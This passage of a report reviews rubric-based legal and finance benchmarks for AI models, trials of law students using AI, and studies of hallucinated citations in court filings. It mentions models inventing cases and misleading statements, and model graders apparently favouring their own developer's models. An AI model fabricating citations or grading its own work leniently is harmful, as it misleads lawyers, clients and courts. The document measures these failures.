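A rubric can give credit for a correct answer in any wording, unlike ROUGE-L, which LawBench uses to score legal advice. A rubric also shows which parts of an answer were missing. The experts who wrote PRBench's tasks drew on questions from their own work or from clients. A second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert then judged whether each criterion was valid.

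In one finance task, a bank wants to keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. The ratio divides the assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash by the cash it expects to pay out, net of receipts, over 30 days of stress. The user asks which early warnings to set and what steps to take when they go off. The rubric has 17 criteria:

| The answer must | Points |
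|---|---|
| Define the ratio correctly | 10 |
| Define one point of failure, such as a ratio below 100% within five days | 10 |
| Give at least three numerical warning triggers | 10 |
| Name four particular steps to take after a warning | 10 |
| Explain that the triggers come from working backwards from the point of failure | 9 |
| List at least three measures to monitor live | 8 |
| Meet seven criteria worth 7 points each, such as naming who does what | 49 |
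| Meet four smaller criteria worth 6, 5, 4 and 3 points | 18 |
| Total | 124 |

The score for a task is

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

An answer that meets every criterion except the first, because it inverts the ratio and divides the payments by the assets, scores 114/124, or 0.92. But if a bank followed that answer, its warning system would show an improvement as the bank ran short of cash. With assets of 130 and expected payments of 100, the true ratio is 130% and the inverted one is 77%. If the assets fell to 90, the true ratio would drop to 90%, below the minimum, while the inverted one would rise to 111%.

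An error that the rubric's writer didn't foresee doesn't lower the score. Suppose an answer defines the ratio correctly but includes advice to count bonds that the bank has already pledged as security for other loans. Regulators don't allow this, because the bank can't sell those bonds. No criterion covers the mistake, so the answer could still score 1.00.

Many rubrics include negative criteria. One legal task concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer after a warrantless search of his home and was charged with illegal recording. An answer loses between 4 and 7 points, out of about 155, for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. If the case didn't exist or didn't support the argument, a judge could penalize a lawyer for citing it in court, but the answer would lose less than 5% of the total points.

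The same rubric takes off 8 to 10 points for mentioning pretrial motions or defences such as suppressing evidence. This penalty is harder to defend, because the user asks for a strategy before trial and another criterion rewards noting that the search may have been illegal, so many lawyers would at least mention suppression. The independent experts rejected 6.1% of all criteria, or about one per task.

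In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models led with scores of about 0.5 in both finance and law. On the "hard" subset, they led with 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. These scores were lower partly because Akyürek and colleagues chose the hard tasks by the low scores of the models they were testing. Newer models consistently did better than older ones, so the current generation would probably score much higher.

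### Passing every criterion

To handle disqualifying errors, Vidgen and colleagues included only essential criteria and required an agent to meet all of them. The answer with the inverted ratio would fail under this rule.

To make the tasks realistic, professionals played the roles of partner, associate and client on an invented project for five to ten days, writing emails, spreadsheets and reports. An agent then receives the resulting files, an average of 166 per project. The work it has to produce is often short. In 422 of the 480 tasks it is a message, such as one giving a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and 92 tasks are graded on a single criterion. Those tasks are difficult because the agent has to find and update the right numbers, but they don't test drafting.

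Gemini 3 Flash did best in January 2026, passing 24.0% of all tasks and 25.9% of law tasks on a single attempt. It passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 13.4% on all eight. A professional who ran it once would therefore often see it fail a task that it could do.

Gemini 3 Flash's lead may be partly due to how the tasks were written. Contributors could test drafts against GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to be harder. Those three models later scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which weren't used for this testing, took the top two places. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 wasn't used either and scored 15.2%.

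Harvey's LAB applies the all-or-nothing rule to much longer rubrics. In one task, a partner asks for a memo on the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent has to find the contracts that give the other party new rights if the company changes hands, assess the risk and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the two it misses could change the economics of the deal.

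Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on the 120 private tasks. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed 27.1% of the tasks. If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, as the public ones did at launch, it missed about two per task on average.

How much those two omissions matter depends on what they are, since the criteria include formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, and missing either kind fails the task. Law firm partners review associates' memos, and a draft with two gaps could save a great deal of time if the partner found them quickly. Neither the 27% nor the 96% measures how long finding them would take.

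Long rubrics also magnify grading errors. In APEX-Agents, the model grader wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that human experts considered met. If a grader made independent errors at that rate on a 60-criterion memo, the chance that a perfect memo would pass is

0.981⁶⁰ ≈ 0.32

Harvey's graders may be more accurate, but Grupen and colleagues give no error rate for them. Mistakes in the rubrics can also cause an agent to fail. The November version of the private set dropped 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each was in a different task, even a perfect agent would previously have failed 14% of the tasks. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to errors in the test. A score for lawyers doing the same tasks would show how many, but Harvey has not published one.

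### Language models as graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so all the rubric tests in the table use language models to check the criteria. For PRBench, two experts and several models graded the same answers to 101 tasks. The chosen grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59, so the model was about as good as a second expert. But 0.59 is far below the 0.85 that FLUE's headline labels reached. If half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that two experts disagreed on about one in five criteria.

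Agreement was much higher for APEX-Agents, whose criteria are short and often concern a single figure. The model grader matched the human label on 736 of 747 criteria. The difference suggests that graders agree more when criteria are factual, but a test with only factual criteria can't measure the quality of an argument.

Model graders can also favour their own developer's models. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and it agreed with them less often when judging strong OpenAI models. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash was both the grader and the top-scoring model. Vidgen and colleagues checked 84 of the marks it gave its own work and found one undeserved pass. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

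The grading may also favor longer answers. No criterion in the bank rubric has a negative weight, so a longer answer can gain points by mentioning more things but can't lose any. In PRBench, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best ones and scored lower, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched Sonnet's finance score with much shorter answers.

A more serious weakness is that a grader using a rubric looks only for what is on it. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tries to fix this. Three models, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, grade each task, and a further check compares the work with the source documents. A task scores zero if the work contains an invented statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

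| Model (early December 2026) | Criteria met | Serious inventions per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal version of Astra, but made more than fifty times as many serious fabrications. A firm that looked only at the rubric scores might have chosen the model whose work was most likely to mislead a client. The check probably also explains some of the difference from Vals AI's results, where Wonder Full passed 23.3% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. The two companies use different graders and software, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

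The rankings also depend on the kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the GDPval tasks but 29th in Vals AI's legal test, with 9.2%. The legal test has only 120 tasks, so a score of 27% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is larger than the gaps between the top few models, but much smaller than the gap between 27% and 9.2%.

### Chemistry and legal scholarship

Chemistry has fewer tests of this kind. *ProfBench* (2025) has 80 tasks with rubrics, including 20 at the level of a chemistry PhD and 20 at the level of a finance MBA. Twenty tasks are too few to rank models with similar scores. *FrontierScience* also includes research problems in chemistry, with rubrics that give credit for intermediate steps, so a chemist can see where a solution went wrong. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote and checked the problems, but each problem covers only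 part of a research project.

In law, *LEXam* (2025) uses open questions from 340 law exams. A panel of models grades each answer, and human experts checked that the grades matched their own judgement. The 2025 models had particular trouble with questions that required structured legal reasoning. Exam questions are still simpler than a client's problem, because the examiner has already selected the relevant facts.

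### Clients, instructions and private tests

Most of these tasks also come with clearer instructions than real work does. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a version of GDPval with prompts 42% as long, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. A professional would ask the client, but GDPval doesn't allow questions. Harvey's instructions, at about fifty words, are closer to what a busy partner would give, but an associate could ask the partner for more detail, and the task folder always contains the relevant documents.

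About 30% of PRBench's tasks are conversations with several turns. The experts held these conversations with other models in advance, so a tested model writes only the last reply and can't earn credit for noticing early on that the user has asked the wrong question.

Benchmark makers also have to decide how much of a test to publish. Mercor released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and correct outputs, so anyone can check them for mistakes, but developers could also train on them. Harvey's 120 private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check whether they resemble legal work or whether more of the criteria are impossible to meet.

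An employer can avoid both problems by testing models on its own unpublished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave six current models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A law firm could do the same with closed cases and have partners who remember what the client needed grade the models' work.

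## Trials and records of professionals using models

Harvey's benchmark and others like it grade what a model produces on its own. At work, a lawyer asks for a draft, corrects some of its mistakes and misses others, so the result depends on both the lawyer and the model. A randomised trial can measure that result directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. This makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference too large for luck to explain comes from the model.

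### Law students with and without a model

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without access to GPT-4. GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essay questions, and its effect depended heavily on the student's initial skill.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, moved from exams to realistic legal tasks. About 60 students completed four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. The researchers timed them and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task.

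In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview is an early version of the reasoning model o1. Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex, combines a language model with retrieval from a legal database, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The 127 students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two with neither, as Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes. Working lawyers advised on the six tasks, which included an email to a client, a memo and a contract. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from the working paper:

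| Compared with students working without AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in four of the six tasks | About 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, in five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in all the work | 11 | 3 |

Quality improved in litigation tasks, such as analysing a complaint, but not in the contract task. The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview deepened the analysis in three tasks. A client would probably get a better-written memo sooner, but this trial is weak evidence that it would contain fewer mistakes.

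The hallucination counts are small, at 11 with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent. If every student finished, each tool contributed to 254 pieces of work, so there was about one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent. Students without AI made about as many as those with Vincent. If the two tools were equally prone to error, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 17. The result suggests, but does not prove, that retrieval reduces hallucinations.

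The productivity figures from this trial are higher than the table would lead a reader to expect. If productivity means quality divided by time, the best case for o1-preview is work that is 28% better in 28% less time:

1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78

That is a gain of 78%, but the working paper reports gains of up to 140%, and the published version up to 130%. The researchers may have averaged each student's own ratio, and a few very fast students can raise that average a great deal. The time savings are easier to interpret, and they exceed the 11% that GDPval's figures implied for GPT-5, perhaps because students could fix weak drafts.

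Two law firms and the two universities paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex supplied their tools free but gave no money.

A later University of Minnesota trial, summarised in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, had about 100 upper-level law students synthesise source materials, apply them to a client's problem and revise the resulting memo. Those who used AI for the synthesis did it faster and 50% to 70% better. Nobody had AI for the second step, but the students who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers suggest that AI had given them a stronger analytical foundation. But a student who starts from a better summary of the law will probably write a better analysis anyway, so the result doesn't show that using AI improved anyone's reasoning.

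In the last step, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak memos often improved, while some strong ones got worse. The researchers attribute this to AI sometimes replacing careful thinking. Noise in the grading could also explain part of the pattern, because a memo that earned a high mark by luck will tend to get a lower one the next time. The last step had no group that revised without AI, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

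AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) goes too far in calling the productivity claim "empirically settled", because the participants in all these trials were students working on tidy assignments. A senior lawyer who already works quickly might save less time. GPT-4 and o1-preview are also several generations old, so current models could produce larger gains.

### Reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles

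When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by issuing a default judgment. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases where the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the court should have reduced the amount.

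They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages in the case file, and the model copies out the passages that matter. A program checks that each passage appears in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages. In one case, the complaint gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment. The reviewer has to confirm that a sworn declaration supports this date and that the creditor sued within four years of it.

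The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with at most 10 minutes per case. Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 25.9% less time. The table shows accuracy over 204 reviews in each group. The last column shows the accuracy a reviewer would get by always answering "satisfied", calculated from the number of defective cases.

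| Requirement | Defective cases | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant | Always "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and deadline | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
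| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

A reviewer who always ticked "satisfied" would have been more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements but would have caught no defects. FinBen's fraud data has the same problem.

The assistant mainly reduced false alarms. On the payment date and deadline, the published precision and recall imply that unaided students rejected about 71 cases, 42 of them wrongly. Students with the assistant rejected about 54, 23 of them wrongly, and found 31 of the 32 real defects, compared with 29 for the unaided students. The gain in catching serious defects is less certain. Of 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment, unaided students caught eight and assisted students caught nine. The clearest improvement was on requests that exceeded the complaint, where unaided students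 caught 11 of 18 and assisted students caught 17.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on almost every requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues call this over-reliance and found that the gains from good recommendations outweighed it.

The effect in a real court could be larger or smaller. Court staff have more experience than the students but less than half the time per case, and the court's standard procedure doesn't include the checklist that both groups of students used. The researchers also sampled 92 cases from requests for judgment. Six had defects that should have stopped the judgment, and the court had rejected none of them.

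### Errors in commercial research tools

Lawyers also buy AI tools from the companies that run legal databases, and some of these companies advertised that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with more than 200 legal queries. They published their plan before running the test and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement.

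Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, less often than GPT-4. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries, which is safer for a lawyer than a false answer but not very useful.

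A quick check would miss some of these errors. Lexis+ AI answered an abortion question with the standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer would have to check that the case was still good law as well as that it existed. The tools date from 2024, and the overall error rates probably differ from those in lawyers' daily work because the researchers designed the queries to expose weaknesses.

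In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would have got 50%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions. STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had helped to build, got 83%.

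The gold answers came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling them. The researchers found that many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions the attorneys had missed, including self-employment programmes in five states. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, which may also have found provisions the attorneys overlooked, so the 92% isn't comparable with the 58% and 64%.

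Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, report similar problems. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one defender described asking a research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but the case didn't support it. Another defender got a wrong answer from ChatGPT at first, but found the right statute fairly quickly after some "babysitting".

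*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports on work with a public defender's office in New Jersey. The team tried Google's NotebookLM, a general question-answering tool, and a search of federal and state case law. Neither was accurate or easy enough to verify, and the team turned to a search of the office's own past briefs.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The figure comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since 2025.

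*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the newest figures are also the most likely to rise, because courts may take months to rule on a filing and a tracker may find recent decisions late.

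Hicks writes that most of the cases in the total involve people representing themselves, so it is not a count of careless lawyers. *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court cited a figure of 239 cases by American lawyers in February 2026. Trackers also define cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British list that reached 100 cases in October, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

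Counts of this kind can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody records how many filings people prepare with AI, and some errors go unnoticed by both the judge and the opponent. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations. If lawyers and litigants filed a million AI-assisted documents in a year and courts reported errors in 1,500 of them, the recorded rate would be 0.15%, but the true rate would be 1.5% if courts caught one bad filing in ten.

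Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The share of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

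These documents had about 11 citations each on average. If errors are independent, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one hallucinated citation is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹¹ = 0.53

for GPT-5.1 and 0.13 for the best GPT-4o version. In reality, errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. A lawyer would still need to check every citation from either model.

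Software can do part of that checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 was 0.55, which implies a precision of about 0.41, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be higher in real briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test.

### Did benchmark scores predict the results?

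In the Los Angeles study, students generally gained most on the requirements where the assistant, working alone, was furthest ahead of unaided students. On the payment date, the assistant led by 9 points and the students who used it gained 10. On the sworn declaration, the lead was 1 point and the gain 2. The exception was checking the request against the complaint, where the assistant led by 3 points but the students gained almost nothing. Chance errors in the unaided students' scores affect both the lead and the gain, so the two appear to match somewhat more closely than they do.

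That score came from the same files, questions and gold answers as the trial. A general legal benchmark such as LawBench is much less like the work it is supposed to represent. In the exam study by Choi and Schwarcz, the benefit from GPT-4 depended on the question format, so multiple-choice scores would have poorly predicted how much it helped with essays.

A stronger model can also make a particular error more often. GPT-5.1 is stronger overall than GPT-4o but invented citations more often. A lawyer who chose between them by overall benchmark scores would have picked the one whose citations needed more checking.

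A benchmark's design can hide errors that matter in use. In CaseHOLD, an American test, the model reads an excerpt from a court opinion that cites another case, then picks that case's holding, or ruling on a point of law, from five options. Demir (2026) found in *Commit or Abstain?* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every item. In the 1,670 items with no correct holding, Gemini still picked a holding 37.8% of the time, and the older GPT-4o mini 85.6% of the time.

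This is the same kind of mistake the public defender encountered with the Missouri question. It is also common in court. According to Demir, 933 of 2,203 matters in a public tracker involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for. LawBench's reading comprehension task can't reveal this weakness because it has no unanswerable questions.

Benchmarks also test models on well-formed questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms, often with mistaken ideas about the law, and that a model will probably accept those ideas and build on them. The paper predicts this and does not measure it. But self-represented people account for most of the filings in Charlotin's database, so a score on questions that lawyers wrote may be a poor guide to how well a model serves the users who most need help.

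Evidence from use also goes out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change fast, and that each study covers particular tools on particular tasks. The better models of 2026 are still far from reliable without a reviewer. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best of thirteen models answered 42.9% of research questions fully correctly.

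Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants help most where a person can check an answer faster than produce one. For analysts and chemists, this may be the most useful lesson from the legal trials. An analyst can check a ratio against a company report in a minute or two, but can check a share-price forecast only after the price has moved. A chemist can confirm a molecular formula with free software, but testing a proposed synthesis may take days in the laboratory.

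The benchmark papers in these fields don't measure how professionals use models. FinBen simulated trading without analysts, and Guo and colleagues compared proposed syntheses with patent records without running the reactions. A bank or laboratory therefore can't tell from a high score on either benchmark how much time its staff would save, or how many of the model's errors they would catch.
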